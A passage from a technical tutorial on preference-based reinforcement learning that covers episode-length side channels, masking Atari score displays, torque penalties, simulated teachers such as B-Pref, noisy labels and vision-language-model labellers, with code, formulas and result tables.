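The order of the wrappers matters. If `LearnedReward` is outside `AbsorbAfterDoneWrapper`, the reward model scores the steps at the flag like any others, and a constant reward of −0.1 per step gives every policy a return of −20. If `LearnedReward` is inside, the agent receives the model's −0.1 per step before the flag and the wrapper's 0 after it. Reaching the flag at step 110 then earns −11 again, which restores the side channel.

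CartPole also needs a new reward. Its built-in reward is +1 on every step, so once all episodes last 500 steps, good and bad agents get the same total. The designer could instead give +1 only while the pole is within 12 degrees of vertical.

The *seals User Guide* (Gleave, Freire and colleagues, 2020) describes ready-made versions of common tasks, including MuJoCo robots, with episode boundaries and other side channels removed. The observation also contains everything needed to calculate the reward, so a reward model can in principle learn it.

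The imitation library enforces this practice by default. It stops with an error if a user tries to train GAIL, the related method AIRL, or the 2017 preference method on a variable-horizon task. Setting `allow_variable_horizon=True` overrides the check. The check does not apply to behavioural cloning, which copies an expert's actions, or to DAgger, which also asks the expert what to do in states the agent reaches. Both learn from individual steps and never add up rewards over an episode, so they cannot exploit its length.

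### The submarine that never surfaced

Removing the endings can also make a task harder to learn. In the Atari game Seaquest, the player steers a submarine, shoots enemies, picks up divers and has to surface before the oxygen runs out. Ibarz and colleagues withheld the signals for lost lives and finished games, as in the 2017 experiments, and their agent never learned to surface in any version of their method. With simulated labels and demonstrations, it scored about 500 points. The same kind of agent scored 12,400 when trained on the true reward, and the expert who provided the demonstrations averaged about 74,000.

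Ibarz and colleagues say the agent fails to surface because episode boundaries were removed. Surfacing takes time that the agent could spend shooting, and when the oxygen runs out, the game restarts. The benefit of the extra shooting time outweighs the small penalty for losing the game.

As an invented example, suppose shooting earns 0.1 per step and $\gamma=0.99$, so that shooting forever is worth 10. If surfacing takes 50 steps without a shot, its value is $0.99^{50}\times10\approx6.1$. When running out of oxygen ends the episode, it is worth 0, so the agent should surface. When the ending is hidden, running out of oxygen leads to a new game with a full tank, which is worth nearly 10 minus the penalty. The agent should then surface only if the penalty is more than about 4.

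The penalty therefore has to be large enough, and the reward model has to learn its size from comparisons, which convey size poorly. Ibarz and colleagues also suggest a related cause, that the labels did not convey how much more the game rewards bringing a full load of divers to the surface than shooting enemies. They did not test the two causes separately. The agent that scored 12,400 had the true reward and probably ordinary episodes as well, so comparing the scores does not show how much of the gap came from hiding the endings.

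Fixed episodes can also waste experience. An untrained agent drops the pole in CartPole after roughly 20 steps. If the simulation then runs to step 500 without a restart, about 96 percent of the agent's early experience comes after the pole has fallen. Ordinary reinforcement learning has good reason to end episodes early, since this avoids the waste. `AutoResetWrapper` avoids it too, but risks making failure have little consequence for the agent, as in Seaquest.

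### When variable horizons are defensible

The documentation for the imitation library accepts variable horizons in three cases. Researchers may want to study the bias itself, for instance by comparing fixed and variable versions of a task. Programmers may want to check that their code runs on such tasks. The third case is a task with a trivial ending condition and a complicated goal, such as a robot that has to solve a Rubik's cube but whose episode ends if it falls over. The robot can learn from the ending to stay upright, but not how to solve the cube. Even then, the documentation recommends that researchers disclose the side channel prominently.

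By this standard, the Gym Hopper is a poor choice for testing whether an agent can learn from labels, because staying upright is a large part of the task. Comparing the agent with one trained on a constant reward would help, since only the difference between their scores could come from the labels.

In a fourth case, the ending is itself the human feedback. Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, study emergency stops, in which a supervisor halts a robot that is behaving unacceptably. Hiding the stop would remove the signal the agent is supposed to learn from, but that signal may reveal little. In their simulated Moon landing, the supervisor stopped the craft whenever it descended too fast near the ground. An agent trained only to avoid being stopped learned to stay away from the ground and never landed. Pronovost and colleagues got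 the agent to land by starting from a policy that already encoded some knowledge of the task and penalizing departures from that policy.

### Practice in 2025 and 2026

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses fixed-length episodes in every task, from 100 steps in a small grid world to 5,760 in a task that involves controlling a simulated patient's blood glucose. If the patient dies, the episode continues in an absorbing state in which all observations, actions and rewards are zero. The experimenters cut each blood glucose episode into three clips and discard any clip that consists entirely of the absorbing state. In a task where ordinary steps earn negative rewards, however, giving zero reward after death would make dying early score higher than surviving.

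*MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that learns one reward function from preferences, demonstrations, ratings and emergency stops together. The paper tests the method on grid worlds and on CartPole-v1, Acrobot-v1 and LunarLander-v3, a landing task whose episodes end when the craft crashes or comes to rest. It uses the environments' standard names and does not mention any change to how episodes end.

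The scores of agents that learned only from 256 simulated preferences suggest that this matters. On this scale, a random policy scores 0 and a policy trained on the true reward scores 100.

| Task | Score from preferences alone | What the built-in reward tells the simulated teacher |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole-v1 | 92.2 | Nothing: every step earns +1 |
| Acrobot-v1 | 74.4 | Almost nothing: every step earns −1 until the last |
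| LunarLander-v3 | 47.5 | A good deal: the reward changes as the craft approaches the pad |

The simulated teacher compares the average reward per step of two 32-step clips. On CartPole, with its standard reward, that average is always 1, so the teacher chooses at random and its labels contain no information. On Acrobot, a clip that ends in success averages −0.97 instead of −1, and the teacher's formula gives it only a 54 percent chance of being preferred to an unsuccessful clip. Agents did best on CartPole despite its random labels.

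LunarLander's greater difficulty explains part of this pattern, but not how an agent learned to balance a pole from random labels. The learned reward probably came out mostly positive, and because an episode ends when the pole falls, the agent collected more reward by keeping it up. Baur and colleagues also tuned their settings separately for each task and type of feedback, which could favour settings that happen to produce the right sign. Training one agent on a constant +1 and another on a constant −1 in each environment would show how much of each score an agent can get without any feedback.

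## Hiding scores and dropping penalties that viewers cannot see

Most Atari games display the score on the screen, which the agent still sees in full even when a wrapper hides the end of each episode. The built-in reward is the change in that score, so the observations reveal the reward that the researcher is trying to withhold.

### Reading the score instead of the game

An Atari reward model typically receives the last four frames. If the score display changes between two of them, the player has just scored. A network can detect this from one small patch of the screen, without recognizing the digits or anything else in the game. In a game where players only gain points, the number of changes in a clip equals its total clipped reward, so a model that counted them could reproduce an oracle's labels almost perfectly. The agent would perform well, but the experiment would not show whether a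 network can learn to judge play from comparisons. This matters because tasks such as training a robot to clean tables have no score display.

Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, found a reward model that relies on the score display. They trained networks to predict the true reward in games played by an expert agent, then blurred one region of the screen at a time and measured how much the prediction changed. In Seaquest, the score display had the most consistent effect. In Breakout, which also shows a score, the ball's position mattered most. The results differ because Seaquest updates its display on the step that gives the reward, while Breakout updates it one step later, after the model has to make its prediction.

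Michaud and colleagues then removed the score from the screen without retraining the models. The Breakout model's predictions stayed correct, but the Seaquest model's became much noisier.

### What researchers black out

Christiano and colleagues covered the score with a black rectangle in all seven of their games: BeamRider, Breakout, Enduro, Pong, Q*bert, Seaquest and Space Invaders. They also blacked out the enemy ship count in BeamRider and the speedometer in Enduro. The ship count changes when the player destroys a ship, so it provides much the same information as the score. In Enduro, according to Ibarz and colleagues, points accumulate at a rate proportional to the car's speed, so the speedometer nearly displays the reward.

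*Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (2019) introduces T-REX, which learns a reward from ranked demonstrations. Its developers masked more of the screen to stop the network from learning to look only at the score, for instance by recognizing how many digits the score had.

| Game | Christiano and colleagues | T-REX |
|---|---|---|
| Every game tested | Score | Score and remaining lives |
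| BeamRider | Enemy ship count | Enemy ship count and sector number |
| Enduro | Speedometer | Bottom half of the dashboard, which shows the car's position in the race |
| Seaquest | Nothing more | Divers collected and oxygen gauge |
| Hero | Not tested | Power level and inventory |

It is hard to decide how much of the screen to mask. The T-REX mask for Enduro left the odometer visible, and the trained reward model responded to it as well as to the cars and the sides of the road. Masking can also hide useful information. Without the oxygen gauge in Seaquest, a reward model cannot easily distinguish surfacing just in time from surfacing for no reason. T-REX applies its masks only when learning and predicting rewards, so the policy can still see the gauge.

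The seals package, which also supplies wrappers for hiding episode endings, has a `MaskScoreWrapper` for this job. In Gymnasium's current interface, it amounts to this:

```python
class MaskScore(gym.ObservationWrapper):
    def __init__(self, env, regions):
        super().__init__(env)
        self.regions = regions

    def observation(self, obs):
        obs = obs.copy()
        for top, bottom, left, right in self.regions:
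            obs[top:bottom, left:right] = 0
        return obs
```

The researcher lists the rectangles to cover, and the wrapper blacks them out in every observation, including the first one after a reset. The original wrapper in seals can also fill them with another colour. It calls the two sides of each rectangle `x` and `y`, but applies `x` to the first dimension of the image, which runs from top to bottom in an Atari frame. A programmer who assumes `x` is horizontal will cover the wrong part of the screen.

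`MaskScoreWrapper` changes only the observation, not `info`. If it wraps `AutoResetWrapper`, the last observation that `AutoResetWrapper` saves in `info` still shows the score. Putting the mask inside `AutoResetWrapper` avoids this.

The package's own games do not all use the wrapper. According to *Suite of Environments for Algorithms that Learn Specifications*, the Atari games in seals have episodes of constant length, but most still include the score in their observations. Researchers using these games should therefore check whether the score is visible and mask it if it is.

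### The mask that did not line up

Ibarz and colleagues discovered by accident that a small masking error can severely hurt an agent's performance. Their agents first imitated an expert's recorded games and then played for themselves, with the score blacked out in both sets of images. At one point, the masks on the two sets were slightly misaligned, and the agents' scores fell to zero in the games where they relied heavily on demonstrations. Elsewhere in their paper, this group consists of Hero, Montezuma's Revenge, Private Eye and Q*bert.

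A person would hardly notice such a difference, but a network can use it to distinguish the expert's frames from the agent's own. The training method rewards the network for ranking the expert's actions highest, but only on the expert's frames. The network may therefore have learned to imitate the expert only when the mask was in the expert's position, which it never was during the agent's own games. Ibarz and colleagues did not test this explanation. They tried to make the agent less sensitive by adding noise and stronger regularization (penalties that discourage a network from fitting its training data too closely), but every attempt significantly hurt performance.

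Masks can easily become misaligned when two programs preprocess frames in different orders. Suppose one program blacks out the top 17 rows of the original 210-row image and then shrinks it to 84 rows by averaging neighbouring pixels. Each new row covers 2.5 old ones, so the mask ends 6.8 rows down, and the seventh row is a blend of black and game. If another program shrinks first and then blacks out seven rows, its seventh row is completely black. Running demonstrations and live play through the same code prevents this mismatch.

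### Whether masking changes the results

Michaud and colleagues came closest to measuring how hiding the score affects an agent. They trained agents for 10 million steps with the score shown or removed, using either the true reward or a learned one. The last column of the table gives the second return divided by the first.

| Game | Score on screen | Return with true reward | Return with learned reward | Learned ÷ true |
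|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | Shown | 360.3 | 141.9 | 0.39 |
| Breakout | Removed | 258.5 | 90.1 | 0.35 |
| Seaquest | Shown | 1,746 | 712 | 0.41 |
| Seaquest | Removed | 934 | 540 | 0.58 |

Removing the score lowered the return in every case, even for agents trained on the true reward, which have no reward model. Some of the drop must therefore come from the policy or from chance variation between runs, and the published returns have no margins of error. Relative to the agent trained on the true reward, the Seaquest agent with the learned reward did better without the score, even though its reward model had lost its main source of information, so noisy predictions can still be good enough to train on.

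These reward models learned from the true reward on every step, with the score visible throughout their training. Nobody appears to have published a direct test that trains reward models on preference labels with and without a mask and compares the resulting agents. The test would also need an agent trained on the true reward for each version of the screen, because masking changes what the policy sees. For now, the argument for masking rests on the Seaquest finding and the logic of the experiment, and nobody knows how much visible scores have inflated published results. Masking is still worth doing because it takes little effort.

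### Penalties that labellers cannot see

A score display gives the reward model too much information. Gym's robot tasks have the reverse problem, because viewers cannot see part of the reward in a video. The reward subtracts a penalty for large torques, the turning forces that the motors apply at the joints. Christiano and colleagues removed this penalty because viewers cannot see torques directly, so a reward that includes them is a poor proxy for human preferences.

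The penalty can reverse the correct answer to a comparison. According to Gymnasium's *Half Cheetah*, the robot's reward per step is

$$r=\frac{\Delta x}{\Delta t}-0.1\,\lVert a\rVert^2$$

where $\Delta x$ is the distance moved forward, $\Delta t$ is 0.05 seconds and $a$ is a list of six torques between −1 and 1. Take two clips of 1.5 seconds, or 30 steps. In one, the robot runs at 2 metres per second with every torque at full strength and earns $30\times(2-0.6)=42$. In the other, it runs at 1.8 metres per second with every torque at half strength and earns $30\times(1.8-0.15)=49.5$. An oracle prefers the slower robot. A person who has been told that the robot should move right as fast as possible prefers the faster one.

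On the robot tasks, the reward model receives the agent's actions as well as the observations, so it could learn the penalty from an oracle's labels, but not from the labels of people who see only the video. If the penalty stayed in the reward, an agent trained on human labels would lose points for effort it was never trained to avoid, and the comparison between human and simulated labels would be unfair.

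The size of the problem depends on the robot. The penalty is negligible for the Hopper, but MushroomRL's *Source code for mushroom_rl.environments.mujoco_envs.ant*, a version of Gymnasium's Ant, uses a penalty weight of 0.5, 500 times the Hopper's. With all eight motors at full strength, this Ant loses 4 points per step, as much as it would gain by running at 4 metres per second.

In current versions of Gymnasium, a researcher can remove the penalty with one setting:

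```python
env = gym.make("HalfCheetah-v5", ctrl_cost_weight=0.0)
```

Returns without the penalty can't be compared with standard ones, because the penalty can take up to 600 points from a 1,000-step episode. The agent is also not penalized for wasting energy or straining its motors, which would matter on a real robot. A researcher who cares about effort could subtract a known penalty from the reward model's output and have people judge only the movement.

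In the 2017 pendulum task, where an agent balances a pole on a cart, the cart sometimes left the screen. Christiano and colleagues therefore told labellers to expect many "can't tell" answers, and the data set excludes pairs of clips that received that answer. The reward model would learn nothing from two clips of an empty track, and an agent could in principle avoid being judged by staying out of view. The instructions partly prevented this by asking labellers to prefer a visible, upright pole to one they could not see.

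### Giving the model what it needs to compute the reward

In the adapted tasks in seals, Gleave and colleagues include everything needed to compute the reward in the observation. The main example is the robot's forward position. HalfCheetah's reward depends on how far the robot moves during a step, but the standard observation leaves out its position along the track and includes only its forward velocity, which is a close but inexact substitute. Suppose the robot moves from 3.00 to 3.12 metres in one 0.05-second step while its velocity rises from 2 to 3 metres per second. The reward for forward movement is $0.12/0.05=2.4$, which differs from both velocities and from their average of 2.5. With both positions, the model can calculate 2.4 exactly. In *imitation*, Gleave, Taufeeque and colleagues (2022) list five robots from seals, including HalfCheetah and Hopper, whose observations always include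 position.

The model needs the observations from before and after the step to do this subtraction. The `LearnedReward` wrapper passes only the earlier observation and the action, so its model would have to predict where the robot ends up. Changing the observation may therefore require changing the reward model's inputs too.

The Farama Foundation explains that many of Gymnasium's robot tasks omit position values because the reward is calculated from them, which leaves the algorithm to infer them. The omission also keeps the policy from depending on position. A reward model that sees the position could come to depend on it. Because skilled agents travel further, the model might learn that being far to the right is good in itself and reward a robot for standing still there. Hiding the position only from the policy would not prevent this, but labelled clips of slow robots far along the track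 would help.

### When the scenery changes

A reward model can also depend on parts of the scene unrelated to the goal. In a small example by Michaud and colleagues, an agent on an 11-by-11 grid receives a reward of 1 for reaching a goal block. The agent covers the block when it arrives, and the reward model learned to output 1 whenever no goal block was visible. When they deleted the block from the image, the model still gave a reward of about 1, although the agent had not reached the goal.

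With two goal blocks on the grid, one always remained visible. The model then gave about 0 for reaching a goal and slightly less for every other step. Agents trained on these distorted rewards did almost exactly as well as agents trained on the true ones, because reaching a goal still earned more than anything else. But if the grid contained an object that removed the goal blocks, this model would reward the agent for going to that object instead.

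The best-known case in a standard task is Enduro, where the scenery changes from daylight to snow, night and fog. In addition to the usual task of overtaking cars, Christiano and colleagues tested a second one, using about 1,300 comparisons to train an agent to drive level with other cars. The agent did this for much of each episode, but changes in the background confused it. The researchers did not determine whether the policy or the reward model was at fault.

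Matthew Rahtz, a programmer who published a reproduction of the 2017 work on GitHub, attributes the confusion to the reward model. He added a time limit to Enduro so that each episode ends before the weather changes. This limit doesn't reveal the goal, because it doesn't depend on how well the agent drives. However, it makes the task easier, since the agent never has to drive through snow or darkness.

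Rahtz also suggests randomly changing the colours of the frames so that the reward model learns to ignore colour, but leaves this for others to try. He suspects that the model may simply memorize examples, because a labeller judges nearly every position the car can take on the track. If so, new scenery would make all those positions unfamiliar, and labellers would have to cover each kind of weather separately.

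## Simulated teachers that answer from the built-in reward

In most experiments, an oracle gives the preference labels by choosing the clip with the higher built-in reward.

Researchers use oracles mainly to save time. Testing one algorithm ten times on each of the four tasks in *B-Pref*, with 1,000 labels per run on the two walking tasks and 10,000 on the two robot-arm tasks, would take 220,000 labels. At 900 an hour, roughly the rate of the people who taught the Hopper to do backflips, one person would need about 244 hours to provide them, whereas an oracle answers instantly. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) cites a review of the literature from 2012 to 2024, which found that researchers had tested fewer than half of the proposed algorithms with people other than themselves.

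Using an oracle in place of a person assumes that the person would value exactly what the formula rewards, including things that a video doesn't show. It also assumes that they would weigh every step of a clip equally, notice any difference in total reward, however small, and never press the wrong key.

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *SPEAR* that using an oracle contradicts the purpose of learning from preferences, because the oracle needs the reward that is supposed to be missing. This is a fair objection to using oracles to train robots for new tasks. It matters less when researchers use oracles to compare algorithms, because they need a known reward anyway to grade the results. The more serious problem there is that an algorithm may do well only because its teacher never errs.

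### A teacher with adjustable faults

*B-Pref* addresses this with a simulated teacher that has five adjustable faults. It labels a pair of clips as follows:

```
R1, R2 = total built-in reward of clip 1 and clip 2

if the larger of R1 and R2 is below skip_threshold:
    give no label
else if R1 and R2 differ by less than equal_threshold:
    call it a tie
else:
    choose clip 1 with probability P, otherwise clip 2
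    with probability epsilon, switch to the other clip
```

The probability $P$ comes from a version of the Bradley-Terry formula with two extra settings:

$$P[\sigma^1\succ\sigma^2]=\frac{\exp\big(\beta\sum_{t=1}^{H}\gamma^{H-t}r^1_t\big)}{\exp\big(\beta\sum_{t=1}^{H}\gamma^{H-t}r^1_t\big)+\exp\big(\beta\sum_{t=1}^{H}\gamma^{H-t}r^2_t\big)}$$

Here $r^1_t$ is the built-in reward at step $t$ of clip 1, and $H$ is the number of steps in a clip. The rationality constant $\beta$ sets how reliably the teacher picks the clip with the higher weighted sum of rewards. At $\beta=0$ it chooses at random, and as $\beta$ approaches infinity its choice becomes deterministic. A discount $\gamma$ below 1 makes the teacher myopic by giving later steps in the clip more weight than earlier ones. This discount is separate from the one the agent learns with.

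Rewards differ in scale from task to task, so fixed thresholds would not work everywhere. The skip and tie thresholds therefore depend on how well the agent is currently doing:

$$\delta=0.1\times\frac{H}{T}\times R_{\text{avg}}$$

$R_{\text{avg}}$ is the agent's average return and $T$ is the length of an episode, so the threshold is a tenth of the agent's current average return per clip. As the agent improves, the teacher skips clips it would once have labelled and treats larger differences as ties.

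An oracle has an infinite $\beta$, which *B-Pref*'s code writes as −1, and none of the faults. Each of the other five teachers changes one setting. (The paper's appendix lists a mistake rate of 0 for the Mistake teacher, which would make it an oracle, but the main text and the code both use 0.1.)

### One pair of clips, six teachers

For example, suppose two 50-step clips come from the DeepMind Control Suite's Walker task, which gives a reward between 0 and 1 per step. In clip 1 the robot walks well and then stumbles, earning 0.8 per step for 25 steps and 0.4 for the next 25, a total of 30. In clip 2 it starts badly and recovers, earning 0.3 per step for 25 steps and 0.8 for the next 25, a total of 27.5. If the agent's average return is 600 over 1,000-step episodes, the threshold is $0.1\times0.05\times600=3$.

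| Teacher | Setting changed | Calculation | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | None | 30 is more than 27.5 | Clip 1 |
| Skip | Skip threshold of 3 | The better clip's total, 30, is above 3 | Clip 1 |
| Equal | Tie threshold of 3 | The totals differ by 2.5 | Tie |
| Myopic | $\gamma=0.9$ | Weighted sums are 4.2 and 7.6 | Clip 2 |
| Stochastic | $\beta=1$ | $1/(1+e^{-2.5})\approx0.92$ | Clip 1, with probability 0.92 |
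| Mistake | $\epsilon=0.1$ | $1-0.1=0.9$ | Clip 1, with probability 0.90 |

The Myopic teacher reverses the oracle's choice because it gives the last ten steps about 65 percent of the weight. The Skip teacher would reject the pair only if both totals were below 3, which might happen if the robot lay on the ground in both clips.

On this pair, the Stochastic and Mistake teachers look almost the same. If the totals differed by 10 instead of 2.5, the Stochastic teacher would almost never be wrong, while the Mistake teacher would still be wrong one time in ten. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) draws the same distinction, noting that random mistakes corrupt easy and hard comparisons alike and so produce labels that no reward function can explain. The Stochastic teacher's errors instead follow the Bradley-Terry formula that the reward model assumes. With enough labels, how often the teacher is wrong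 on similar pairs shows how close the clips are in reward.

The Stochastic teacher's error rate depends on the scale of the reward, which makes it hard to compare between suites. Two 50-step Walker clips whose rewards differ by 0.05 per step, or 5 percent of the maximum, differ by 2.5 in total, and a teacher with $\beta=1$ gets them wrong 8 percent of the time. On a Meta-World task with rewards from 0 to 10, 5 percent of the maximum is 0.5 per step, or 12.5 over a 25-step clip. The same teacher's error rate then falls to about 4 in a million, which makes it practically an oracle.

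### What the benchmark showed

*B-Pref* compares two algorithms, PEBBLE, which relabels stored experience, and PrefPPO, a version of the 2017 method that uses PPO to train the agent. The four tasks are Walker-walk and Quadruped-walk from the DeepMind Control Suite, and Button Press and Sweep Into from Meta-World. In Sweep Into, the arm has to sweep a cube into a hole. The agents observe joint and object positions instead of images. For the walking tasks, the score is a normalized return:

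$$\text{normalized return}=\frac{\text{average return of the agent trained on labels}}{\text{average return of an agent trained on the built-in reward}}$$

For the Meta-World tasks, the benchmark measures performance by success rate. It reports the interquartile mean over ten runs, with a 95 percent confidence interval. To keep the comparison fair, all agents, including those trained on the built-in reward, start with the same kind of reward-free exploration.

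PEBBLE beat PrefPPO in most of the environments, with the largest gains on the robot arm. Both did fairly well with the Oracle, Skip and Equal teachers, whose labels are never wrong, but often did badly with the Mistake and Stochastic teachers. An algorithm's score with an oracle can therefore overstate how well it would perform with a labeller who is wrong one time in ten.

On the harder walking task, Quadruped, agents learned more from the Equal and Skip teachers than from the oracle. The paper doesn't explain why, but the loss function suggests why ties might help. An oracle gives the same label whether the total rewards of two clips differ by 0.01 or by 30, and either way the loss pushes the model's predicted totals apart. A tie pulls them together, which is closer to the truth when the clips are nearly equal. If this is right, forcing a labeller to choose between two similar clips can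 harm learning even when the choice is correct.

As in the original PEBBLE experiments, agents on Quadruped did best when the queries were pairs for which the reward models' predictions differed or were uncertain. Choosing pairs to cover as many different situations as possible was slower than choosing at random and no better. The Equal teacher labeled more of the uncertain pairs as ties, yet agents still learned more from them. The timing of the labels made little difference, and asking for twice or half as many at the start brought no large gain over asking for the same number in every session.

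*B-Pref* also reports that label smoothing, a standard remedy for wrong labels, barely helped against the Mistake teacher. Smoothing replaces a label of (1, 0) with (0.95, 0.05). *B-Pref* attributes this method to Christiano and colleagues, but their 2017 correction changes the predicted probability instead of the label. When the model confidently predicts one clip and the label wrongly favors the other, smoothing only reduces the slope of the loss from about 1 to 0.95, so the wrong label affects training almost as much as before. The 2017 correction removes almost all of that effect, so smoothing's poor result is weak evidence about whether the 2017 correction works.

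### Errors that depend on the clips

The Mistake teacher is equally likely to err on every pair, whereas a person is more likely to confuse two clips that look alike. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Kethireddy and Das, 2026) tests several kinds of error that depend on what the clips contain. In one, the teacher mislabels the pairs whose states and actions are most similar. In another, it mislabels the pairs for which the reward model predicts the closest returns, on the assumption that pairs that are hard for the model are often hard for a person. A hybrid combines these two, and another kind depends on the size of the robot's torques, which can make its movements look unstable.

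Most of the experiments use *RIME* (2024), a method for handling wrong labels. It flags labels that strongly contradict the reward model's predictions and flips some of them. The table shows the average return on the DeepMind suite's Cheetah for different shares of wrong labels.

| Pairs that the teacher mislabels | 10% wrong | 20% wrong | 30% wrong | 40% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pairs | 652 | 555 | 473 | 309 |
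| Most similar clips | 585 | 568 | 381 | 270 |
| Closest predicted returns | 550 | 455 | 182 | 2 |
| Hybrid of similarity and predicted returns | 562 | 508 | 295 | 0 |

RIME detects wrong labels by their loss, which explains why errors on uncertain pairs are so damaging. If the model gives each clip a 50 percent chance of being preferred, either label produces a loss of 0.69, so the loss doesn't show which label is wrong. Agents also learned most from uncertain pairs in the query experiments on Quadruped, so an error there probably does more harm. Li and colleagues suggest that confusing two similar clips usually does less harm because similar clips tend to have similar rewards.

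The pattern varies between tasks. On Walker, errors on uncertain pairs did less damage than random errors when up to 30 percent of labels were wrong. Across the three DeepMind tasks with 10 percent of labels wrong, 20 of the 24 combinations of task and error type gave a lower return than random errors. But some of these gaps are tiny. On Quadruped, the return was 568 with the torque-based errors and 575 with random errors, while individual results varied by hundreds of points over only five runs.

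RIME, a method built for noisy labels, did not reliably defend against them. Li and colleagues compared it with PEBBLE, SURF and RUNE, none of which tries to detect errors. One of these three beat RIME in 94 percent of cases on Cheetah, and in more than half on Walker and Quadruped. SURF often did worst, perhaps because it creates extra labels from its own reward model and so multiplies the teacher's errors. RUNE, which encourages the agent to explore where its reward models disagree, was usually the most stable.

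The assumption that people err where the reward model is unsure still needs testing. Early in training, a model may predict similar returns for a robot that is walking and one that has fallen over, though no attentive person would confuse the two. Li and colleagues' results show that the pattern of errors matters as well as the rate, but not which pattern is realistic, because they leave studies with people to future work.

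### Vision-language models as labellers

A vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and produces text, can label clips without access to the built-in reward. Like a person, it uses the images and a description of the goal. The built-in reward is then used only to evaluate the agent.

In *RL-VLM-F*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024) showed a vision-language model two images from the agent's experience and a sentence describing the goal. The model first wrote an analysis of how well each image met the goal, then used a second prompt to turn the analysis into a label: first image, second image or no clear difference. The method discards pairs with no clear difference and trains the agent with PEBBLE on the remaining labels. On three of four tasks, agents did worse when the model gave a label without first writing an analysis. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision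 Language Model Guidance* (2026) nevertheless uses one call per pair instead of two.

The method matched or beat training on an oracle's labels on six of seven tasks, including CartPole, opening a drawer and straightening a rope, and fell short only at folding a cloth. On Sweep Into it did better than the oracle. The oracle's labels follow the built-in reward, which includes points for grasping the cube. Wang and colleagues suspect this explains the result, because the arm doesn't need to grasp the cube to sweep it into the hole.

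For the Meta-World results, the simulator made the robot arm transparent to direct the model's judgments to the object. RL-VLM-F also judges one image at a time, so it needs tasks whose progress is visible in a single image. A single frame can show how far a drawer is open, but not how fast a Cheetah is running. This helps explain why later work has mostly used robot-arm tasks too.

Wang and colleagues found that the models labelled pairs correctly more often, and answered "no clear difference" less often, when the two images differed more in how far the task had progressed. Li and colleagues saw the same tendency in three sizes of Qwen2.5-VL, a family of open models. On CartPole, the smallest model mislabelled 46 percent of pairs, close to chance, but most of its errors were on pairs of similar images. The agent trained on its labels had a return of −201, compared with −2,237 for an agent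 trained on labels with random errors at the same rate. For the two larger models, which mislabelled 7 and 0.8 percent of pairs, the agents given random errors did better, but this comparison is weak because each model had only one run. On Meta-World's Soccer task, even the largest model mislabelled about 30 percent of pairs, and none of the agents learned the task.

Wu and colleagues identified two other faults in RL-VLM-F's prompt. The model tended to favour a clip because of its position, often the second, and it sometimes attributed details of one clip to the other. Their method, SPEAR, has the model describe each clip separately before comparing them and encourages it to abstain if the evidence is weak. To avoid wasting queries, a small network predicts the probability $D$ that the model will give an answer, and SPEAR ranks possible queries by

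$$\text{score}=D\times\text{expected information from the answer}$$

A very informative pair with only a 10 percent chance of an answer therefore scores below a pair that is a fifth as informative but almost certain to get an answer. SPEAR also starts training with a rough reward that the model writes as code, so that the first clips show some progress on the task.

SPEAR's average success rate on six Meta-World tasks was 88.9 percent, 23.3 points above the best earlier method based on vision-language models. Most of the gain came from Drawer Open, where success rose from 11 percent with RL-VLM-F to 87 percent with SPEAR, and Button Press, where it rose from 13 to 58 percent. Both methods always succeeded at closing a door. In RL-VLM-F's original experiments, however, it matched an oracle at opening a drawer, so its performance seems to depend heavily on the setup.

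Other methods change the form of the answer or how the agent uses it. *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) asks a vision-language model to rate one behaviour at a time. *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback without Reward Modeling* (2025) trains the policy directly on the model's preferences. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a few labelled comparisons to label many others. When ties are excluded, its generated labels agreed with the built-in reward 97 percent of the time on a drawer-opening task but only 67 percent on Sweep Into, which again suggests that accuracy on one task is a poor guide to accuracy on another.

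A model can also rank several images in one call. Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026), in *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna rank three, four or five images at a time. They fitted the reward model with the Plackett-Luce formula, which treats a ranking as a series of choices: the best image of all, then the best of those left, and so on. If the reward model gives three images 3, 1 and 0, the probability of ranking them in that order is

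$$\frac{e^3}{e^3+e^1+e^0}\times\frac{e^1}{e^1+e^0}\approx0.84\times0.73\approx0.62$$

With two images, this is the ordinary Bradley-Terry formula. The best version reached a mean success rate of 86 percent and matched an oracle on Drawer Open. Splitting each ranking into pairs and using the ordinary loss was also competitive, so the benefit may come more from collecting rankings than from the new formula.

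### What counts as one label

Papers usually compare algorithms at a fixed feedback budget, such as 1,000 labels. The same number can represent very different amounts of work and information:

| Kind of query | What the labeller examines | Comparisons that one answer gives | Model calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | 2 clips | 1 | – |
| Rating | 1 clip | None by itself; one with every clip that has a different rating | – |
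| RL-VLM-F | 2 images | 1, unless the model sees no difference | 2 |
| Ranking of five images | 5 images | 10 | 1 |

Kharyal and colleagues point out that 1,000 comparisons require a person to assess 2,000 clips, while 1,000 ratings require only 1,000. Their method, R4, learns from ratings. At each training step, it takes one clip from each rating class, ranks the clips by predicted return, and penalizes the squared difference between each clip's rank and its rating. If three clips have ratings of 1, 2 and 0 but the model ranks them 0, 2 and 1, the loss is $(1+0+1)/3\approx0.67$. R4 uses a smooth approximation to ranking, so small changes in predicted returns change the loss.

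R4 was tested against another rating method and three preference methods, including PEBBLE, on six DeepMind Control Suite tasks, with the same number of simulated labels for each method. R4 learned significantly faster than all the other methods on three tasks and reached significantly higher final returns on four. The simulated teacher assessed twice as many clips for the preference methods, so R4's advantage over them would be larger if feedback were counted in clips instead of labels.

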